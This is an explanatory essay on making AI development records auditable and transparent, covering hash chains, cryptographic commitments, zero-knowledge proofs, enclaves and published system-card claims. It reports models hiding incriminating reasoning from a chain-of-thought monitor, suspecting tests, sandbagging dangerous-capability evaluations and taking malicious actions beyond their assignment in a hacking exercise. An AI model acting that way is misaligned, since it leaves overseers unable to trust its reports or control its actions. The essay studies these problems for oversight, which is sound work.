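# Auditable and transparent records in AI development, and who can use them

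## What it means for a record to be auditable, and to be transparent to someone

Records in AI development are the documents and data that companies keep about how they built, tested and released their systems. Companies publish some of these records and keep many internal. Outsiders rely on both kinds because very few of them can examine a large AI model directly. They rely most on the records of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

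AI development produces several kinds of records. A model card is a short document about one model's intended use, tests and limits. A system card is a longer document that a developer publishes with a release, covering the model, its safeguards and the tests behind the release decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A risk report is a developer's assessment of severe risks, written periodically or for each model. Developers often publish it with parts removed, and someone who has read the full text may then write a redaction summary, stating whether the missing parts mattered to the conclusions. Logs are time-stamped entries that software writes during training, testing and use. Regulatory filings are documents that a developer must by law send to a public authority.

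A record is *auditable* if it is complete and intact enough that a competent person, given access, could check the claims based on it. It is *transparent to an audience* if a named group can see it, understand it and use it in its own decisions. Unlike auditability, transparency is therefore always relative to a particular group.

A record can have either property without the other. Imagine a company that keeps a log of every safety test, in order and protected against tampering, but closes the archive to outsiders. An expert with access could check the company's claims line by line, so the logs are auditable, but they are not transparent to anyone outside. Another company publishes a test score on its website. Everyone can read the score, and customers may well use it to choose a product, but it isn't auditable, because nobody can tell whether it is right without the questions, the answers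 and the marking.

American companies have long had to report their toxic pollution publicly, but Fung, Graham and colleagues pointed out in *Transparency Policies* (2007) that no systematic mechanism existed for auditing the figures, so no one knew how accurate or complete they were. In AI, the current dispute is over publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, for fear that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Evaluators working under such terms might check much that the public never sees.

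### Auditability as something a company builds

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes for developing, testing and maintaining it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed in advance. That capacity depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and the paper places most of the work before the audit itself. A system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. The paper also quotes Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, who in 1996 called an audit "an active process of making things auditable". In Power's view, auditors and organisations have to negotiate what will count as acceptable knowledge, and the organisation has to become able to supply it.

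This means a company cannot add auditability at the end. If nobody saved the model's answers during a test in March, no auditor can read them in June. In its framework for AI documentation, the Shorenstein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, therefore asks developers to start documenting when they first conceive a system. But in the industry Verma and colleagues describe, developers juggle several projects and tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional.

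A record can be auditable, or transparent to someone, without being published. The European Commission's expert group on AI said in 2019 that a system can be open to independent auditing while information about business models and intellectual property stays private, and PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* repeats this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and makes access to non-public information part of its definition of auditing. Under that definition, third parties with deep, secure access to such information evaluate a developer's systems and practices against standards and verify the developer's safety and security claims.

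### Disclosure and the people it is for

Much of the literature on transparency is not about AI. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguished clear transparency, which gives access to reliable information about how an institution behaves, from opaque transparency, in which an institution releases information that does not reveal how it behaves. He also distinguished soft accountability, in which an institution must answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, in which it also faces consequences. Under these definitions, a company could publish a long report and answer every question about it, but still be accountable only in the soft sense if it faced no consequences.

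In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international policies that require organisations to publish information, such as financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the consumers, investors, workers and residents it was supposed to help. They argue that new information has to become part of people's existing decision routines, reaching them at a convenient time and place and in a form they can understand.

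Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, later described this as an "action cycle". Users must see the information, understand it and use it in making a choice. The organisation that disclosed it must then notice that choices have changed, and respond by reducing the risk or improving the service. If any step fails, the cycle stops. American reports on chemical hazards in the workplace failed early in the cycle because they were so detailed and technical that the workers they were meant to protect largely could not understand them. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County worked better. Their transparency and auditability support each other, since diners can understand a letter grade at a glance and can learn something from it because health inspectors have inspected the kitchen.

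Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies, once required to disclose toxic pollution, reduced it before the public or the press had reacted, which doesn't fit a strict reading of the cycle. So disclosure can change a company's conduct even if nobody reads the disclosure, provided the company expects someone to. Disclosure can also do harm, since hospitals that must publish some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming. A developer that publishes a single safety score faces a similar temptation to improve it and neglect aspects of safety the score doesn't measure.

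*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) raises a more basic doubt, about whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. People who call for transparency tend to assume it is, but the paper gives ten reasons to reject that assumption. For example, an organisation can bury the important page under thousands of unimportant ones, and a system may have changed by the time anyone finishes reading about it. Engineers with total access to the design of image-recognition software have also been unable to say precisely where its errors arose. Ananny and Crawford argue for looking instead at the whole arrangement of people, code and institutions. Their argument is persuasive about the inner workings of a model, but less so about a list of failed tests, which a chemist or a security engineer can often understand.

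Even a readable record needs somebody who wants to read it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) describes the 2050 Calculator, an energy and emissions model that the British government opened for anyone to inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that openness had made people less inclined to contest the results. This is the impression of one model's developers, and nobody measured the effect. But if they were right, people trusted the model more because it was labelled "open-source", even though no outside scrutiny had justified that trust.

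### Five questions

These failures differ enough that it helps to ask about them separately. Five questions will do it.

1. Does the record exist? Some facts leave no trace. Ananny and Crawford pass on an example from the researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos: a program might compute a variable that corresponds to race, hold it briefly in memory and discard it, and no freedom-of-information request could then recover it.

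2. Is it complete and unaltered? A document can be genuine and still describe last year's model. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model's capabilities or safeguards, and many keep no proper track of versions.

3. Who may open it? Outside researchers often have only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and read outputs, while internal teams may have white-box access and can inspect the model's internals. Insiders do not see everything either. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes, outsiders often meet behaviour in real use that never appeared in controlled tests.

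4. Can they interpret it? Kemper and Kolkman quote a developer of Pensim2, a simulation model used in British government, who worked with the model's parameters and had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. That developer had all the access one could ask for.

5. Can they act on it? A patient may understand exactly why a diagnostic program is unreliable and still have only one hospital within reach. An employee may find a flaw and have no one to report it to.

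Whether a record is auditable depends on whether it exists and is complete. Whether it is transparent to a given group depends on whether that group can access it, interpret it and act on it. A record must exist before anyone can open it, but otherwise meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a group may be locked out of a complete archive, or may be able to open one that has many gaps.

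### Who the audiences are

Whether someone can access, interpret and act on a record depends on who they are. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* that complete internal documentation does not guarantee that interested outsiders will receive it, and that what a company does publish may omit the most relevant details. One document also cannot serve every reader. A dense technical report of more than fifty pages suits AI researchers but is too difficult for most other readers, and the documentation that European law requires for policymakers will probably lack the practical detail a business needs to install the system. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies, and found only mixed support for the ways documentation is supposed to improve governance.

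Standards writers have begun to define good documentation in terms of its intended readers. The Shorenstein Center's framework defines "legible" as clear to the intended audience and "actionable" as useful to it (NISO, *Shorenstein Center Releases Framework for AI Transparency*, 2024). The international standards body ISO (2025) has published a taxonomy that relates each item of information about an AI system to the objectives of different stakeholders.

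Eight audiences matter for the oversight of AI, and each has its own decisions to make. A company's board can approve a release, delay it or fund more safety work. Staff can fix a fault, object internally or report a concern outside the company. Outside assessors, people or organizations independent of the developer that test models or check claims, can endorse a claim, qualify it or decline to endorse it. Regulators can ask for more information and, where the law allows, order changes or impose fines. Business customers can buy a system, reject it or limit how they use it. Independent researchers can repeat a test and publish their disagreement. Affected people, such as job applicants whom a program screened out, can complain, seek a correction or sue. The public can choose among products and press politicians for different rules.

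### An invented example: a safeguard that blocks 98%

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a chatbot to block dangerous requests. The developer tests it on 2,000 harmful requests and announces that it blocked 98% of them, which means it let 40 through.

The record behind the announcement has three layers. The first is the headline figure. The second is the set of 40 failures, with the text of each request and the chatbot's reply. The third is the full test logs, which contain all 2,000 requests and replies, the mark each reply received, the versions of the model and the safeguard, and an entry for every run of the test, including any that the developer chose not to report.

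| Audience | With the headline figure | With the 40 failures | With the full test logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Ask why 2% is acceptable | Delay release if any failure is grave | Commission a check before approving |
| Staff | Compare versions of the safeguard | Repair the specific gaps | Find which kinds of request fail most; report an undisclosed run |
| Outside assessors | Question it, but not confirm it | Judge how serious the failures are | Recount, re-mark, and endorse or dispute the 98% |
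| Regulators | Ask for the evidence | Press for a fix to a particular danger | Establish whether the public claim was accurate |
| Business customers | Compare products roughly, if rivals ran the same test | Add filters for the failures that matter in their trade | Little, unless they employ someone to read the logs |
| Independent researchers | Run a test of their own from outside | Try variations on the live product | Repeat the whole analysis |
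| Affected people | Very little | Recognise a harm they have suffered | Give an expert evidence for a claim |
| Public | Form an impression | Debate whether such failures are tolerable | Almost nothing without an interpreter |

The headline failure rate of 2% doesn't show whether the 2,000 requests were a random sample of what attackers really send. If they were, sampling error would put the true rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. The figure also doesn't show how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once.

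A reader who can see the 40 failures can judge whether they are all crude jokes, which are a nuisance, or include even one workable recipe for a nerve agent, which is a reason to stop the release. The reader still needs to know how many requests the test contained on each subject. Suppose 30 of the 40 failures concern biological weapons. If the test contained 1,000 requests on that subject, the safeguard failed on 3% of them. If it contained 100, the safeguard failed on 30%, a serious weakness that the overall 98% success rate hides.

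The full logs show the total number of requests, and they also let an assessor check how the developer classified each one. An assessor might draw a random sample of 200 from the 1,960 requests counted as blocked and find that the chatbot had given the requester what they wanted in 6 of them. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 59 further failures among the 1,960. The estimated total would then rise from 40 to about 99, and the block rate would fall to around 95%. An assessor who saw only the original 40 failures could not have found these errors, because they were among the requests the developer had counted as successes.

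Most customers and nearly all of the public will never do this work themselves, so they need someone to do it for them. Weil and colleagues consider third parties critical because they translate complex information into a form that others can use. An assessor's one-page opinion could be more useful to a customer than the logs themselves. But the customer then has to trust the assessor, and competence alone is not enough to justify that trust. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, was well qualified to review Pensim2 because it used the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question the approach.

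Even a sceptical assessor needs complete logs. If the developer ran the test five times and deleted all but the most favourable run, the assessor could recount every line that was left, find no error, and confirm a figure that the deleted runs would have contradicted.

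## How records are made checkable, and how they can be checked without being published

If a developer's own files are the only evidence of how many tests it ran, it can delete runs without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the developer has to record more than the figures it wants to report, and someone outside the company has to hold evidence that the developer cannot change.

### What the record has to contain

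To rerun the 98% safeguard test, an assessor needs the requests, replies, marks and version numbers in the full test logs. She also needs the settings, such as the standing instructions the model received, how random its replies could be and how many attempts each request got. If another AI model marked the replies, she needs its version too.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, public information seldom gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. In training data records, Verma and colleagues describe missing details about how developers processed their datasets, as well as inaccurate labels, especially in data from outside vendors.

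Failed and discarded runs belong in the record along with the reason for discarding them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that one frontier developer tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the top score. Even if all 27 scores were honest, the published one would make the model look better than it is. If the variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 27 would on average be about 20 points too high.

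The record should also cover decisions. An entry might show that on 14 March a named engineer ran version 3.1 of the safeguard on 2,000 requests and 40 got through, and that on 17 March a named manager approved the release because none of the 40 involved weapons. A reader with no technical knowledge can find some faults by checking the names and times. For example, if the log shows that the decisive test took place on 19 March, the manager approved the release on some other basis.

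### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. With a well-designed function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain applies this to a whole log. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, the fingerprint after that entry is

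hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint, and therefore on every earlier entry.

A toy function can show the effect. Let H multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new entry and keep the remainder after division by 1,009, starting from h₀ = 1. Suppose a developer logs three runs of its safeguard test, in which 112, 71 and 40 harmful requests got through. The developer later changes the 71 to 41.

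| Entry | Original log | Original fingerprint | Edited log | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 143 | 112 | 143 |
| 2 | 71 | 468 | 41 | 438 |
| 3 | 40 | 422 | 40 | 501 |

An outsider who received the number 422 on the day of the third run recomputes the chain, gets 501 and knows that something has changed. If she also has the earlier fingerprints, 143 and 468, she can see that the first mismatch is at entry 2. Deleting that entry would have given a final fingerprint of 437, which doesn't match 422 either. In this toy example, someone could bring the final number back to 422 by changing the third entry to 970, but finding such a replacement is infeasible with a real hash function.

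This works only if the outsider already holds the fingerprint. A developer that keeps the whole chain to itself can edit entry 2, recompute everything after it and present 501 as the original. So the developer has to send the latest fingerprint, daily or after every run, to someone it does not control, such as an assessor or a timestamping service.

An intact chain can still contain false entries. If an engineer typed 40 when the true number was 90, the chain preserves the 40. Similarly, a timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain date, but not that the events it describes came later. A developer could run a test, see a score of 98% and only then register a "planned" pass mark of 97%. A run that nobody logged also leaves no break in the chain.

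### Finding what is missing

Sampling entries from a log and checking them is a good way to find inaccurate entries, but it cannot find missing ones. Accountants have the same problem with unrecorded sales, so they start with delivery notes from the warehouse and look for the matching invoices.

To check a list of AI tests, the checker needs a second list to compare it with, from a source the testing team does not control. This could be a cloud provider's bills, the job list of the software that assigns work to the company's computers, or records of payments to the people who marked the replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power. Those records could serve as the second list, since a test run uses computing time even if no one writes it up. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence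 Research Institute, describes a design that would gather the second list physically, using devices that tap the network connecting the computers. Separate equipment with no outside connection would then evaluate a random sample of the captured data.

Suppose that a fraction f of the events on the second list are missing from the company's record. The checker picks an event from the second list at random and looks for it in the record. The chance that it is there is 1 − f. If she repeats this n times, independently, the chance that every event turns up, and that she therefore notices nothing, is

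(1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of events are missing and she makes 59 checks, the chance that she finds no gap is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, so she finds at least one about 95% of the time. For the same confidence she needs 299 checks if 1% of events are missing, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. As a rule of thumb, she needs about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of events missing.

Checks like these are good at catching careless record-keeping, where gaps are common, but much less good at catching fraud. A company hiding one disastrous run out of 2,000 needs only one gap, and 59 checks would find it about 3% of the time. Comparing the two lists in full works better against that kind of concealment. A computer can do this quickly if both lists use the same job numbers, and people can then look into the events that don't match. Neither method works if the same staff can edit both lists. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves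 its highest assurance level for audits that could rule out serious deception by the company, and describes such audits as not yet feasible.

### Committing to a file without showing it

These checks only work if the checker is allowed to read the records. Developers often refuse access to protect their models. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model on them. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

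A cryptographic commitment lets either side fix the contents of a file without revealing them. To commit to a file, the company combines it with a random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. The commitment must be *hiding*, so that the published string reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, so that the company cannot later present a different file as the one it committed to (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). The random number matters when the contents are easy to guess. If a company published a plain hash of "98%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

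Until the company opens the commitment, readers know only that it has chosen a file. Afterwards, anyone who sees the file can confirm that it is the same one. A tester can commit to questions in the same way. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a company could compare successive models on a secret benchmark and publish only the benchmark's hash, so readers could confirm that each model was tested on the same questions.

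A company can also commit to every intermediate number in a model's calculation, then reveal a few parts that the checker chooses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that making this commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof of about 3.4 MB took 12.4 milliseconds. In exchange for this speed, the company shows the checker some of the model's internal values and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the check can miss an alteration in the parts that stay hidden.

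### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South and colleagues applied these proofs to models' test scores. The developer translates the model's calculation into a long list of equations. It then runs the test as usual and, for each answer, constructs a proof that the equations hold for that question, that answer and the secret weights. It publishes the results, the proofs and a hash of the weights.

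Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights. The reader learns the score, that one fixed model earned it, and the model's general type. In the simplest version the reader also sees every answer, but the developer can keep the answers private by adding a proof that certifies only the total. The hash also lets a customer who later suspects that the company has switched to a cheaper model challenge it to prove that a particular reply came from the tested one. Random challenges give some assurance about all the replies and require far less computation than proving each one.

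In 2024 this was practical only for very small models. Proving a single token (a word or piece of a word) took about 46 minutes for the largest language model that South and colleagues tried, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 2,000 questions would take 64 days on one machine.

By November 2026 the size limit had increased by a factor of more than a million. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system and compared the two. The table also includes zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* used as its baseline.

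| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Keeps weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 s per 1,024-token window, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

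At FlashProve's rate, the same 2,000 answers would take about five hours to prove on one chip, if each question fitted in a single window. Proving with FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much. A developer may well accept that overhead for a safety test it runs a few times, even if it would never accept it for every customer's request.

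The two systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. That may be enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for a safeguard test in which the dangerous instructions come on the third page of a reply. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but they leak enough information that an outsider could recover the model's weights from about 20,000 of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

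Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can vary with the hardware and the workload. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Llama 4 at 90.6% to 93.2%. A proven score therefore applies to the whole-number version, and it applies to the company's product only if the company serves customers that version.

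Proofs about training have advanced less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, with proving times from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. Each proof covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

### Tests inside attested hardware

Attested hardware takes much less computation than a proof, but it requires trusting the chip maker. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in a closed-off area of memory, called an enclave, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running there, and outsiders can check the signature before they send in any data.

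In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a test procedure on this. The auditor loads encrypted questions and test code into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs one overall result together with hashes of the model and the test. This signed record goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model inside an enclave can see its score and confirm that it is the model that was tested, without learning anything about the weights or the questions.

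The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $2.61 on similar processors without one, so the enclave roughly doubled the cost. On a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models, the same work cost $0.12. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches the run without an enclave.

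Nvidia's H100 GPU can itself work as an enclave, which removes most of this penalty. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported using one to test a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, decrypted and marked the replies. Google did not see the questions, and AVERI did not see the weights. The paper puts the overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia blog post, and reports no measurement from the pilot. An earlier test in 2024, with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of data. Legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing overhead does. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, however, and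 the largest models would need a cluster.

The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing. AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but a regulator investigating a company it suspected of cheating probably should not accept them.

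Enclaves also have technical weaknesses. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them and propose running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But one compromised chip would then be enough to leak the model or the questions.

### Whether it was the right test

All these methods certify that a particular calculation took place. A critic could object that the quality of the test matters more than the arithmetic, and that a valid proof of a poor test is of little use. South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

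Luck and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer who knows the audit questions in advance can cheat the audit. The developer leaves the training procedure unchanged but forges the training data, so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit and fails elsewhere. One such model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed throughout, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the forgery. Similar attacks worked on fairness and privacy audits. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable.

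Their remedy is for the developer to commit to its model and training data before the auditor draws the questions from a source the developer has not seen. The next audit needs new questions because the developer may have learned the old ones. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions will, within a small error, show the same property on new data of the same kind.

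But "of the same kind" is vague, which leaves two problems that cryptography cannot solve. A safeguard test written entirely in English reveals little about how well the safeguard resists attackers who write in Thai. Schnabl and colleagues mention that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. A proof would then certify the misleadingly low score.

The objection is therefore correct, but proofs are still useful. A proof would stop a developer from inventing a 98% block rate, but not from proving the result of the best of five runs and omitting the other four, so an auditor also needs the independent list of runs. Somebody must still read the questions and judge whether they fit the claim. The public cannot do this if the questions are kept private to stop developers from training on them.

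The AILuminate test can be partly checked without publishing its prompts. Working groups at MLCommons defined the hazards and what counts as a violation, while outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure agreements. People can dispute the definitions without seeing the prompts. But they have to rely on AVERI, or another assessor who has read the prompts, to judge whether they test for those hazards.

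## What model cards and system cards let the public check

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card or system card, without cryptographic proof. Readers can check the arithmetic and, if the model is publicly available, repeat some of the tests. They have to trust the developer for everything else, including many of the claims about severe risks in 2026 cards.

### How two pages became three hundred

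Model cards began as short documents for models that did one task. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), almost all of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release each model with a page or two describing its training and test data and giving its accuracy for different groups of people. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. One sample card described a program that detects smiles in photographs and gave separate error rates by age and gender. The test photographs were public, so a reader with access to the program could have repeated the test.

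Developers often left the useful parts of model cards blank. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers had filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately. Some users probably notice the cards, but the rise in downloads doesn't show that anyone checked what they contained.

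Chatbots are used for many different tasks, and their documentation grew longer as the list of things that could go wrong grew. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 dealt mainly with the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. By June 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, as the programmer Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 in September and a third for Fable 5.2 in November.

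Google splits the material between a model card and a separate safety report. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind describes model cards as "essential information" and hopes they will help developers who build on the model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers topics such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in more than ninety pages.

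The developer decides what goes into a card, apart from what Californian and European law now requires. It often publishes the card on the day of release, too late for readers to influence the decision to release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its card together on 3 September 2026, when its staff were already using the model.

Even a long card can leave out basic facts. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter that reduces personal information.

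### Reworking a health score

Some published scores are easy to check, up to a point. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well a model helps clinicians. Longer answers tend to score better on this test, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters:

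68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

The sum is correct, but that doesn't show that the 68.2 is accurate. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. Readers had little chance of catching that error by checking the arithmetic, but they might have caught it by running the HealthBench questions on Astra, since both the questions and the model were public.

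Safety tests are harder to repeat this way. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the product's filters and other safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. The public gets the model with the safeguards on, so an outsider who sees a dangerous request fail may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a filter stopped it.

### Two safety claims and the five questions

OpenAI also claims that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it works as a coding agent. To test this, the company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. It removed the last step of each conversation, had both models redo it, and used another AI model to simulate the replies of any software they called. A monitor then graded each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would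 strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biological risk exercise from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk.

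| Question | Astra: 53% fewer severe flags | Mythos 5.2: 15 working days, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record exist? | OpenAI describes one: both models' results on 54,218 tasks, with grades | Anthropic describes one: the teams' reports and the graders' estimates |
| Is it complete and unaltered? | A checker would need the task logs and a list of the tasks OpenAI left out | A checker would need every submission, including any from teams that gave up |
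| Who may open it? | OpenAI and anyone it admits; the public sees totals and four short examples | Anthropic and anyone it admits; the public sees summary figures |
| Can readers interpret it? | They can interpret the counts, but not judge how much the monitor missed | They can interpret the estimates, but not judge how close the model came to the threshold |
| Can they act on it? | Customers can restrict what they allow the model to do | Critics can press for a clearer threshold |

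Readers can use OpenAI's counts to confirm the percentage and to estimate its uncertainty. If the flags are independent of one another, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reduction.

A bigger worry is that OpenAI's monitor detected misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. Each model would then have had about 81 severe cases, so Astra would be no improvement. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be detectable even without the reasoning, so such a large gap in detection is unlikely for deleted files but more plausible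 for subtle deception.

Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is some evidence that suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

An outsider would have difficulty repeating the comparison with the public product. Severe flags are so rare that 1,000 tasks would produce about one for Sol and probably none or one for Astra. A researcher would need roughly 30,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The researcher would also need the models' chains of thought, and even Apollo Research, an outside assessor that tested Astra before release, did not have access to Sol's.

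A narrower test can still contradict the general impression. OpenAI's card reports a simulated hacking exercise run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. Customers who read it would do well to tell the model explicitly what is off limits.

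The biology figures are much harder for a reader to check. The 15 days and the 8.4 days are graders' estimates, and the rise could come from a better model, stronger teams or graders with different standards. Most people cannot repeat the exercise. Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and organisations must apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

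Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Without that number, a reader can see the figures rise from one card to the next but can't predict or dispute the company's decision. He did dispute Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for speeding up AI research. In that case, he could compare the company's judgement with a new outside estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

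### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, tries to measure how much companies disclose in general. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index lists 100 kinds of information and gives a model's developer one point for each kind it discloses.

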